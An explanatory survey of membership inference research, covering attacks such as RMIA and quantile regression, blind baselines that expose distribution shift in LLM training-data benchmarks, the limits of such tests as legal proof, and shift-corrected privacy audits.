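Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri designed RMIA, the attack in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, to work with very few shadow models. For a record x, it calculates

ratio(x) = P_target(x) / P_ref(x),

where P_target(x) is the target's probability for the correct label and P_ref(x) is the average probability from the shadow models. It does the same for many other records z from the population. The score of x is the share of these records for which ratio(x) is at least γ times ratio(z), usually with γ = 2. With a single shadow model, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 against CIFAR-10 models, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA.

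For an unbiased average, half of the shadow models should have x in their training data. The offline version has only models without x, so it estimates

P_ref(x) ≈ ½ × ((1 + a) × P_out(x) + (1 − a)),

where P_out(x) is the average over those models. The attacker chooses a by letting one model attack another. Zarifzadeh and colleagues arrived at 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 0.6 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet.

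If the shadow models were trained on ships and also give the photograph 90%, then with a = 0.6 the ratio is 0.98, much like that of any other non-member. If they were trained without ships, P_out(x) is close to zero, P_ref(x) falls to 0.2, and the ratio rises to 4.5. That is more than twice the ratio of nearly every comparison record, so RMIA gives the photograph a score close to the maximum of 1. A real member to which the target gives 99% has a ratio of 4.95 and gets much the same score. With a = 1, nothing limits the effect of a tiny P_out(x), and the non-member's ratio reaches 9,000.

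Thaker and colleagues included records of the missing class among RMIA's comparison records, which a real auditor couldn't do. Those records also have inflated ratios, which should offset part of the error. Even with this advantage, RMIA often found fewer members than LiRA at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Predicting a threshold from the record

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack without shadow models in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*. The attacker sends the target model a set of non-members and uses their scores to train a single model that predicts a threshold q(x) from a record x. Only a chosen share α of non-members like x should score above q(x). The attacker calls x a member if its score exceeds q(x).

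To learn such thresholds, the model minimises the pinball loss. For a record with score s, this is

loss = α × (q − s) if the score is below the threshold,
loss = (1 − α) × (s − q) if it is above.

With α = 1%, each point by which a score exceeds its threshold adds 99 times as much to the loss as each point by which it falls short. If 100 non-members share a threshold and one scores above it, raising the threshold slightly adds 0.01 to the loss per unit for each of the 99 below and subtracts 0.99 for the one above. These changes cancel, so the loss is lowest when 1% of non-members exceed the threshold.

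Bertran and colleagues prove that the attack has a false-positive rate of α on records from the distribution that supplied its training data. A sufficiently flexible model can also achieve that rate within groups, such as all trucks, but only with data from those groups. With data from every class, the attack outperformed LiRA with up to eight shadow models on ImageNet but fell well short of it on CIFAR-10, perhaps because 25,000 images were too few to learn good thresholds.

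Thaker and colleagues noticed that the method might also work for missing classes. A shadow model has to recognise ships to predict how another model will score them, whereas the quantile model only has to predict scores, and some features that affect scores may be common to many classes. For instance, the target may be less confident about blurred or cluttered photographs of ships and trucks alike. To make the attack independent of the missing label, they used the gap between the two highest logits as the score. They also found the pinball loss hard to minimise directly, so their model predicts a mean and a spread for each image and derives the threshold from those.

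### When the threshold carries over

Thaker and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate stays correct for new classes under certain conditions. Let φ(x) be the list of features in the last layer of the quantile model, and let the threshold be a weighted sum of them. For a non-member x, define the error e(x) as 1 − α if its score exceeds the threshold and −α otherwise. The average of e(x) is zero exactly when the false-positive rate is α. If training has minimised the pinball loss, then for any weights v,

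average over seen classes of (v·φ(x)) × e(x) = 0,

since otherwise a small change of the threshold's weights along v would lower the loss. Now suppose that some v·φ(x) equals the density ratio, meaning how much more common records like x are among the auditor's queries than in the seen classes. Weighting the seen records by this ratio turns an average over them into an average over the queries. The average error over the queries is therefore also zero, and the false-positive rate is α there too.

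The proof's guarantee doesn't cover a missing class whose features never occur among the seen records, because no weighting of those records can represent it. The guarantee also requires the target to score records with the same features in the same way, whatever their class. If the target trained on ten times as many ships as trucks, it may be more confident about ships in general. A threshold learned from trucks would then be too low, and the attack would flag too many non-member ships. Even when these conditions hold, they guarantee only the false-positive rate, and the attack might still find no more than 1% of the members.

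To check the density-ratio condition, Thaker and colleagues reduced the features to two dimensions, estimated the ratio and measured how well a linear function fitted it. The mean squared error was 0.0081 on CINIC-10, 0.0021 on CIFAR-100 and 0.0019 on ImageNet. The attack had its smallest advantage on CINIC-10, where the fit was worst. This is consistent with the theory, although three datasets are weak evidence. An auditor couldn't run this check in advance, because it requires records of the missing class.

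### Results on missing classes

In the main experiments, Thaker and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of a dataset, gave the attacker the other half without one class, and tested the attack on images from that class, both members and non-members of the training set. They repeated this for every class of CINIC-10 and for each of the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100's 100 classes.

On CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA with 16 shadow models found 1.4% of the members on average, barely more than random guessing would. Quantile regression found 3.8%, and in the best group it found 11 times as many members as LiRA. On CINIC-10, its advantage was small.

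On ImageNet, the quantile attack found 9.0% of members when it had data from all 1,000 classes. With 900 classes missing, it still found 3.8% of the members of those classes. The figure was about the same with only 100 missing, so most of the loss came with the first 100. With all the classes but only ten images of each, the attack found 3.9%. Thaker and colleagues compared these results with a single threshold for all images, which did worse, but not with LiRA or RMIA.

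They also removed 10 of 100 classes from a set of Texas hospital records, and 2 of 20 topics from a collection of newsgroup posts that a GPT-2 model had been fine-tuned to classify. At a false-positive rate of 1%, quantile regression found up to twice as many members as RMIA in the hospital records and up to six times as many in the posts. Its AUC was also higher in both cases. For images, the AUC results were mixed, and RMIA did better on the ten-class task.

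A target with stronger regularisation was harder to audit. In one CIFAR-100 test, a tenfold increase in weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, cut the share of members found from 4.6% to 2.5%, but the target's accuracy also fell from 76% to 65%. Thaker and colleagues report that differential privacy stopped the attack. But their private models were about 10% accurate on ten classes and 5% on twenty, no better than guessing, so this test provides little evidence about private models that work.

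### What a positive result is worth

The attack finds 3.8% of members, nearly three times LiRA's 1.4%, but a flag is weak evidence that any single record is a member. If 100 of 10,000 suspect records are members, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 4 members and 99 non-members, so 3.7% of the flagged records are members. That share rises to 30% if one suspect record in ten is a member, and to 79% if half are.

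A stricter threshold wouldn't help much. On ImageNet, the attack found 0.4% of the members of missing classes at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 3.9% when one record in a hundred is a member. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer require a reliable attack to reach 95% precision when one record in ten is a member. No attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can meet that standard, because even one that found every member would have a precision of only 92%.

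Published precision figures can hide this problem. Bertran and colleagues report a precision of 97.5% on ImageNet at a false-positive rate of 1%, for an even mix of members and non-members. If one record in a hundred were a member, only about 28% of the records the same test flagged would be members. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that much of the literature on membership inference makes this base-rate error when it claims serious risks to individuals.

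All these calculations assume that the auditor can set the false-positive rate at 1%. Jebreel and Sánchez tested how well a threshold transfers from shadow models to a target. They trained 256 models, treated each in turn as the target, and set its threshold to the median of the thresholds that gave the other 255 a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The table shows the average results across targets on CIFAR-10 for offline LiRA, which needs no training on the suspect records.

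| Target models | Actual false-positive rate | Precision if half are members | If one in ten is | If one in a hundred is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 0.002% | 99.7% | 97.2% | 81.3% |
| With measures against overfitting | 0.262% | 93.4% | 73.3% | 55.2% |
| Same measures, pretrained network | 0.026% | 56.2% | 37.3% | 32.7% |

When Jebreel and Sánchez instead set each threshold using the target's own members and non-members, there were no false positives, so precision was always 100%. The transferred thresholds were much less reliable on better-trained targets, which were also more accurate classifiers. In the second row, the false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, far more than its mean. A single target with a rate of about 66% could account for both the mean and the standard deviation. An auditor who has only one target can't tell whether it is such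 an exception.

Jebreel and Sánchez's attacker had data from every class. If the auditor has no data from a class, the threshold must also transfer to that class from others. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single threshold can produce very different false-positive rates for different records even when the average rate is right. If ships make up 5% of the records, the overall rate could be 1% while the rate is 20% for ships and zero for everything else, and an auditor with no ship records would not notice.

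Thaker and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring the 1% rate on non-members from the missing class, about 500 images for each CIFAR-100 group. A real auditor doesn't have these images. *RepoMark* (2025), which proposes a way to audit models that write code, also says that in membership inference in general, nobody can guarantee what share of the accusations is false without known members and non-members.

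A police force that lawfully holds such material could measure the false positive rate for the auditor, but it would need hundreds of items that it knows the developer didn't train on. Even with 500 such non-members, 5 false positives would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If one record in a hundred is a member and the attack finds 3.8% of members, its precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

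## Testing whether a language model was trained on a given text

An author who suspects that a company trained a language model on her novels needs non-members, texts the model wasn't trained on, to set a threshold. These are hard to identify because most developers don't publish their training data, which may include much of the public web. She usually can't use shadow models either, because training even one large language model costs too much.

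Researchers have mostly used dates to label texts as members or non-members of the training data. They count texts as members if they were online long before the model's cutoff date and come from sources that developers commonly use, and they count texts from after the cutoff as non-members. Most of these labels are probably right, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Later texts mention later events, and they may come from different sources or have been processed with different software.

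### Loss and Min-K%

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest membership score is the loss, which is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low loss means the model predicted the text well, perhaps because it was trained on it.

Min-K% averages the loss over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, often 20%. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. Suppose a model gives five tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01. The average loss over all five is 1.23, while the Min-20% score is the loss on the last token alone, 4.61. If training on the text raises the last probability to 0.1, the average loss falls to 0.77 and the Min-20% score to 2.30.

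Two other common scores are meant to correct for texts that any model would predict well. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib. The other subtracts the loss of a second model, called the reference model. All of these scores require token probabilities, which a chat service may not provide.

A text can have a low loss for reasons other than membership in the training set. A model from 2022 will tend to have a higher loss on an article about a 2023 event than on an article from 2016, even if it trained on neither, because the 2023 article contains names and facts that were absent from its training data.

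### Guessing from the text alone

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published sets of members and non-members. For each set they built a blind baseline, which guesses membership without consulting the model, using one of three methods:

- Date detection extracts the dates in a text and predicts "member" if all of them fall before a chosen threshold.
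- A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text, ignoring their order, and learns which words are typical of each group. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, because it could otherwise have memorised the members.
- Greedy selection looks for words or short phrases that are common among members and rare among non-members. It repeatedly picks the phrase with the highest ratio of true to false positives, then predicts "member" for any new text that contains one of the chosen phrases.

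The blind baselines outperformed the best published attack on all eight sets. The table shows four of these sets, with the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Best attack using a model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on events, before 2017 | Similar pages, from 2023 on | 43.2% | 94.7% |
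| arXiv, one month | Research papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with translated captions | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site by February 2019 | Old books added later | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, date detection alone found 52.3% of the members, and the bag-of-words classifier found 94.7%. An attack could therefore score 43.2% by responding only to the age of the text. It might also detect some real traces of training, but results on WikiMIA can't show whether it does.

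The one-month arXiv split was meant to remove the difference in age between members and non-members. An earlier version had used all papers up to the cutoff as members. Das and colleagues found 10.6% of those members, without a single false positive, by picking papers that cited nothing from 2022 or later, while the best attack had found 5.9%. Even a one-month gap leaves some clues. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a label used for submissions to a conference with a March deadline. The clues that a paper was a member were weaker, and the difference between 2.7% and 2.5% is too small to mean much. Random guessing would find 1%, so narrowing the window removed most of the apparent leakage along with most of the shift.

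LAION-MI is a test for image generators trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The non-members come from a sister collection in other languages. Their captions were translated into English, and a subset was selected that was hard for a classifier to distinguish from the members. But a few of the members' captions contain Cyrillic letters or special spaces that the translation software doesn't produce. Each of these characters appears in less than 1% of members, so they hardly affect an average comparison of the two groups. But combining such rare clues is enough to beat the published attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

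The Gutenberg members and non-members both dated from 1850 to 1910, but the website had processed them differently, because it had changed the web addresses in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, they still found 16.6% of members.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. They found strong shifts in six datasets that more than ten papers had used, and their bag-of-words classifier often did better than the attacks.

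Benchmarks for models that handle both images and text also have a mismatch between members and non-members. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, trained small classifiers on simple image properties, such as texture, without using the target model. On a set of Flickr photographs, this blind baseline had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the best published attack. On a set with DALL-E images, the baseline's AUC was above 0.99 and the best attack's was 0.84. Earlier work they cite attributes the mismatch in this family of benchmarks to AI-generated non-members, which a classifier can recognise as AI-generated.

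The results for text were mixed. A blind baseline reached an AUC of 0.999 on a newer version of WikiMIA but only 0.58 on a harder version, where the best attack had reached 0.64. Emelyanov and colleagues also found almost no shift between member and non-member images in LAION-MI, with 1.1% of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1%. The shift in that dataset seems to come from the captions.

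### Models with published training data

A fairer test needs a model whose developer has published the training data and set aside comparable texts. The Pile, a public text collection, has an official test set, and developers have trained several families of models on the rest. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters from one such family, Pythia. The AUC was below 0.6 for every source tested except code from GitHub, where it reached 0.72. On the Pile as a whole, the loss had an AUC of 0.51 against the largest model, and the best attack, which used a reference model, had 0.56.

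Duan and colleagues kept the model and the members the same but replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 on. The best AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

Duan and colleagues also found that non-members share many phrases with the training data. In several sources, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in an average non-member also appeared in the training set. When they removed non-members with more than 20% overlap, which an investigator might not count as unseen, the AUC of Min-K% on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79. The remaining texts were unusual for the source and harder for the model to predict.

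The overlap also makes it unclear what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues took arXiv papers from the training set and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. A loss threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members flagged only 2.5% of these near-copies. An author who tests a slightly different edition of her novel might therefore get a negative result even though the developer used the book.

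According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Pile's own split isn't perfectly clean either. Suppose the collection contains two copies of a rare document. Removing duplicates leaves only one if both are in the training set, but both stay if they are in the test set, because researchers compare the test set only with the training set. Earlier work cited in the paper found that a bag-of-words classifier could reach an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits filtered this way.

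Wang and colleagues avoided this by using Pythia models from partway through training. The developers had removed duplicates and shuffled the data before training, so the texts used by step 97,000 should come from the same distribution as the texts not yet used. The blind baselines had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected when the distributions match. The six published attacks had AUCs in the same range, against models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a slight leak. None of the six attacks used a reference model.

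In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) obtained higher scores on a matched benchmark. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and matched members to non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A bag-of-words classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68 and did much better on curated mathematics problems than on other kinds of text. The benchmark excludes non-members that share more than 20% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Given Duan and colleagues' findings, this filter may account for some of the attacks' success. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

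### Stronger attacks

Near-random results can mean either that the model retains almost no trace of individual texts or that the attacks fail to detect it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigates which is true using LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that compares a target with many shadow models. The researchers trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and used 128 shadow models for most attacks. The training data for all the models came from the same pool, so the attacker had data from exactly the target's training distribution.

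The attack worked, but not very well. The AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for models trained on an appropriate amount of data in a single pass, as is common for large language models. It was higher for models trained on the same texts repeatedly, reaching 0.80 for a model trained for ten passes.

Of the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 287 were not members. Half of the texts in the pool were members. If only 1% had been, about 2% of the texts flagged on equally strong evidence would be members.

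Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace directly in a larger training run. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the order of the data and intermediate versions of the model. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with some documents swapped in. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and how well the earlier version of the model predicted them, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's own model, trained without the inserted documents, served as the control.

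For documents that the model had never seen before and saw only once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2% more, on average, than for their partners. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. How much of this an investigator can detect depends on the available reference model:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.519 |
| Min-K% alone | 0.527 |
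| Comparison with the model before this stage of training | 0.603 |
| Comparison with a model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 |
| Comparison with the same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 |

Min-K%'s failure on a clean benchmark is no evidence that the model leaks nothing about its training data. The model on which Min-K% scored an AUC of 0.527 had retained a measurable trace of most documents. Loss and Min-K% miss this trace because a single exposure changes a document's loss much less than loss varies between documents. A high score on WikiMIA is no evidence of a trace either, because the difference in dates between member and non-member texts could produce it alone.

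Measuring the trace does not reliably identify individual documents. Even in comparison with the same run without the documents, a single threshold found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the suspect documents were members, more than 99% of those flagged would be false positives. Repetition makes detection much easier. In a smaller experiment with arXiv papers, the attack found 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures come from only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition, but they suggest that a widely copied novel would be easier to detect than an obscure one.

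Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv, and the model also became better at predicting arXiv papers that they had not inserted. Training on related papers raised the log-probability per token of an unseen paper by 0.042, while training on the paper itself added only 0.023. An investigator who compares arXiv papers with non-members from another source would mistake the gain from related papers for membership. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 unseen arXiv papers with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the test wrongly classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers doesn't remove this error, although a collection is much easier to test than a single document when the non-members are properly matched.

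Differences in file format can mislead in the same way. In some pairs, the text of one document came from a paper's LaTeX source and the text of the other came from a PDF. The institute's model, which had trained on neither version, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84.

### The missing counterfactual

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that membership inference can't prove to a third party, such as a judge, that a production model was trained on someone's data. A convincing test needs a low false-positive rate, and they maintain that nobody can show that a test has one.

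Their argument starts with a precise version of the claim that the developer didn't use a text x. Suppose the developer collected a dataset D that contains x, then flipped a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test accuses a developer who did remove it:

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained on D without x.

Here T is the membership score and S is the range of scores that count as proof of membership. To estimate this probability, an investigator would have to train many models on D without x and count how often the test flags x. Researchers can do this with their own small models, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of D or the details of the training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

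Investigators usually keep the model fixed and count how often the test flags other unseen texts. This doesn't measure how often the test would flag x across models trained without it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x, while every model has a loss of 1 on all other unseen texts. A test that flags any text with a loss below 0.5 would never flag the other texts, but it would wrongly flag x for half of the models trained without it.

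Choosing the other texts more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff may be similar enough, but we can infer little from them about older works. The developer may also have collected a particular source long before the official cutoff, in which case that source's texts from the month before the cutoff are not members even if earlier ones are. Some developers also acknowledge using data from after the cutoff, so the supposed non-members may be members.

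Another proposed test compares a published text with versions the author could have published instead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it has learned about Harry Potter from encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a web where all of those pages are about Leo Osborne.

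The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows that the obstacle is practical. When the data and training method are public, researchers can closely approximate the missing model, and training on the data in a different order reduces accuracy only slightly. But an investigator who knows the training data that well could usually search it for the text instead. When membership inference is needed as proof, the information required to check its error rate is normally missing.

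Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in experiments where researchers control the training data, and as a filter for finding candidates that someone then checks by other means.

### Random insertions and verbatim extraction

A data owner can avoid the problem by creating the alternatives in advance. Suppose a newspaper draws one code at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the source code of an article's web page. Later, it calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 codes and accuses the developer only if the published code is among the ten with the lowest loss. In general, if the owner draws from a set X and requires a rank of k or better,

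FPR ≤ k / |X|,

which is 1% in this example.

If the developer didn't train on the code, the newspaper's random choice had no influence on the model. No more than ten codes can be in the first ten places, so the chance that the newspaper drew one of them is at most 10 in 1,000. This holds even if the model assigns much higher probability to certain digits. The newspaper doesn't need shadow models, non-members from the training distribution or knowledge of what else the developer collected, because it created the relevant distribution itself.

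The code must have no effect on other texts, or the Harry Potter problem returns. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend meaningless strings that hardly anyone except a web crawler will read. The formula limits only false accusations, and the test will still miss the article if the developer's software strips out hidden text or if one exposure changes the model too little to detect. It is also too late to use the test on novels that have been circulating for years.

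Watermarking works on a similar principle. The publisher's software slightly favours words selected by a secret random key when it generates or rewrites a text, and a model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

For texts already in circulation, the remaining option is verbatim extraction, in which the investigator prompts the model until it reproduces a long passage. Lawyers for the New York Times presented such output in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. When given the opening of an article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan, ChatGPT had continued it word for word.

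Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. Let P be the set of prompts that the investigator tries and U the set of plausible continuations. If the continuations are about equally likely for a model that hasn't seen the passage, then roughly

FPR ≤ |P| / |U|.

If a 50-token passage has only two equally plausible choices for each token, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. An investigator who tries 1,000 prompts then has about a one in a trillion chance of getting the exact passage by luck. Real continuations are not equally likely, and Zhang and colleagues leave the exact definition of U open. But the margin is so large that the investigator needs only a rough idea of how predictable the passage is, whereas a membership test depends on small differences in loss. The passage must be long and hard to guess. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or copies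 a passage from the prompt, that is not evidence that it was trained on the text.

Verbatim output of a famous passage is strong evidence that the training data contained those words, but they may have come from a quotation on a website rather than from the book.

Investigators can't extract most training texts this way. For each of the 713 members among LiRA's top 1,000 texts, Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an investigator would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting those tokens. A developer may therefore have trained a model on a novel even if the model doesn't reproduce it.

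## Correcting privacy audits and dataset inference for distribution shift

Privacy audits use random choice to measure how much a model leaks about its training records. The randomness makes the test trustworthy, just as it does for a newspaper that hides a randomly drawn code in an article. Differential privacy gives a proven upper limit on leakage, the training algorithm's ε, and an audit gives a lower limit. The auditor runs a membership attack, and if the attack does better than some value of ε allows, the true ε must be higher than that value. Auditors use this method to find faults in private training software and to measure leakage from models that have no formal guarantee.

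### Why audits include records at random

Audits used to require hundreds of training runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced this to one. The auditor flips a fair coin for each of many records to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, they score the records, guess "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and can skip the rest. The coin flips set the odds of membership at 1:1, and a model with privacy budget ε (and δ = 0) can multiply them by at most e^ε, so each guess is right with a probability of at most

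e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This limit is 50% for ε = 0 and 73% for ε = 1. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. A success rate of 80% corresponds to ε = log 4, or 1.39, but some of the correct guesses may be luck. With 95% confidence, luck accounts for no more than about 39 of them. That leaves 76%, so the auditor can report that ε is at least 1.16. Using the model's weights, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven upper bound of 4.

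Someone who looked only at the records would guess half of the coin flips correctly, however strange the records were. Any accuracy above half must come from the model.

Random inclusion doesn't prevent selection bias. Many auditors try several thresholds and report the highest lower bound, according to *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026). Because the results are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high. In the paper's re-analysis of earlier audits, the reported bounds exceeded the proven limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid bounds were between 5% and 93% smaller.

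### How a model that leaks nothing can fail

Outsiders can't randomly choose which records go into a training set that a company has already used. At best, they know that some records are members and that others are not. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's output is the same whatever its training data, so its true ε is zero. The known members are books published before 2020, and the known non-members are books published after 2023. A classifier can tell the two groups apart by vocabulary and topic. If it is right about 900 of 1,000 books, an auditor who treats membership as random will report that ε is at least 1.8.

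Cebere and colleagues correct for distribution shift with the propensity score π(x), the probability that a record x in the audit is a member, given the record alone. The auditor estimates it with a blind baseline that returns probabilities, namely a classifier trained to separate members from non-members.

Their global correction treats the shift as a separate source of leakage. If every propensity score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, a record's content can change the odds of membership by a factor of at most 4, which adds up to log 4, or 1.39, to the apparent ε. The auditor subtracts this amount, so an uncorrected bound of 1.8 becomes a bound of about 0.4 on the model's own leakage. The corrected bound is valid but looser than necessary, because the method subtracts the worst-case amount for every record, including those with a score near 0.5.

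The pointwise correction adjusts each guess separately. Take an old book with a propensity score of 0.8, and suppose the auditor wants to test whether ε could be as low as 1:

1. The book's content alone gives odds of membership of 4:1.
2. A model with ε = 1 can multiply these odds by up to 2.72, to 10.9:1. A guess of "member" is then right with a probability of up to 91.6%.
3. In an audit with coin flips, the limit would be 73.1%. The auditor therefore keeps the guess with a probability of 73.1 / 91.6, or 80%, and otherwise discards it. A discarded guess doesn't count as correct.
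4. The chance of a correct guess that also survives is now at most 0.80 × 91.6%, or 73.1%, and the auditor can use the same calculation as for coin flips.

For any record, the probability of keeping the guess is

b = (e^ε + e^(−d)) / (e^ε + 1), where d = |log(π / (1 − π))|.

In their experiments, Cebere and colleagues measured leakage with a different parameter, μ. At leakage μ, telling whether a record was in the training set is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number was drawn from, when both have standard deviation 1 and their means are μ apart. With μ = 1, an attacker can correctly classify at most 69% of an even mix of members and non-members. This version of the audit discards more guesses, keeping each with probability e^(−d), which is 25% for the book above and about 1% for a record with a propensity score of 0.99.

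They first tested the corrections on a simple noisy sum with a known leakage of μ = 0.67. They added a feature and gradually increased how much it revealed about membership. The uncorrected bound eventually rose above 0.67, which is impossible for a valid audit, while the corrected bounds stayed below it. The global correction soon became uninformative, but the pointwise correction became uninformative only under the strongest shifts.

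For CIFAR-10, Cebere and colleagues used generated images as non-members. Images from an existing generator looked realistic but were unsuitable, because classifiers could distinguish them from real photographs with an AUC of 0.92 or more. Images from a new diffusion-based generator were similar enough to real photographs to use. With these images, the lower bound on μ was between 0.58 and 0.62 for a network trained from scratch, depending on how they estimated the propensity scores. For a pretrained network in which they trained only a final linear layer, it was between 0.03 and 0.08. This difference is plausible, because training only 20,000 weights instead of 67 million gives the network less capacity to memorise individual photographs.

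They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used text from a second GPT-2 model as non-members.

| Passes through the training data | Uncorrected lower bound on μ | Corrected lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The true leakage is unknown here, so the table can't prove that the corrected bounds are valid. But the two sets of texts were the same at every stage, so a difference between them wouldn't by itself explain why the corrected bound keeps rising. Growing memorisation would explain the rise, and the model's performance on new text was getting worse at the same time.

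The weak point is the propensity score, which is estimated with a classifier. An auditor who overestimates the shift gets a lower bound that is too conservative, but one who underestimates it may accuse a model that leaks nothing. Nobody can certify that a classifier has found every difference between two sets of texts, so Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing it to let sceptics try to build a better one. The classifier also must not use the target model's outputs, because the auditor would then mistake real leakage for distribution shift.

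### Membership as a medical treatment

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to ordinary measures of attack success such as the AUC. It compares training on a record to giving a patient a drug. If coin flips decide which records are used for training, the evaluation is a randomised trial. If the training set is already fixed, the evaluation is an observational study, in which treated and untreated patients may have differed from the start. Randomised evaluations can still contain some error, because adding one record to the training set can change the model's scores for all the others. The paper shows that this error is small when no single record has much influence on the model.

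The correction multiplies the weight of each non-member by π / (1 − π), where π is its propensity score. A non-member with a score of 0.8 gets four times its original weight, and one with a score of 0.2 gets a quarter, so the non-members as a group come to resemble the members.

In one test by Even and colleagues, 90% of the members were clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% were noisy, while the non-members had the opposite proportions. Reweighting lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 they measured with non-members that matched the members' distribution. In another test, they fine-tuned a small language model on the titles of White House statements from the Biden administration and used titles from Trump's second term as non-members. The correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result when the non-members were Biden-era titles left out of training.

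Reweighting becomes unstable when the groups hardly overlap. A non-member with a propensity score of 0.99 gets a weight of 99, and a few such records can determine the result.

### Predicting the missing scores

An auditor can also try to predict how non-members from the training distribution would have scored. This is the approach of Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining*. In the books example, the auditor has no old books that the developer left out. They do have old books from the training set, whose scores may reflect training, and recent books, whose scores can't. They proceed as follows:

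1. They use a separate pretrained network to turn every book into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. From the recent books, they learn how the target model's score depends on the representation.
3. They apply this relation to the representations of the old books, which gives an estimate of how such books would have scored if the model had not trained on them.
4. They run the audit with these predicted scores as the scores of the non-members.

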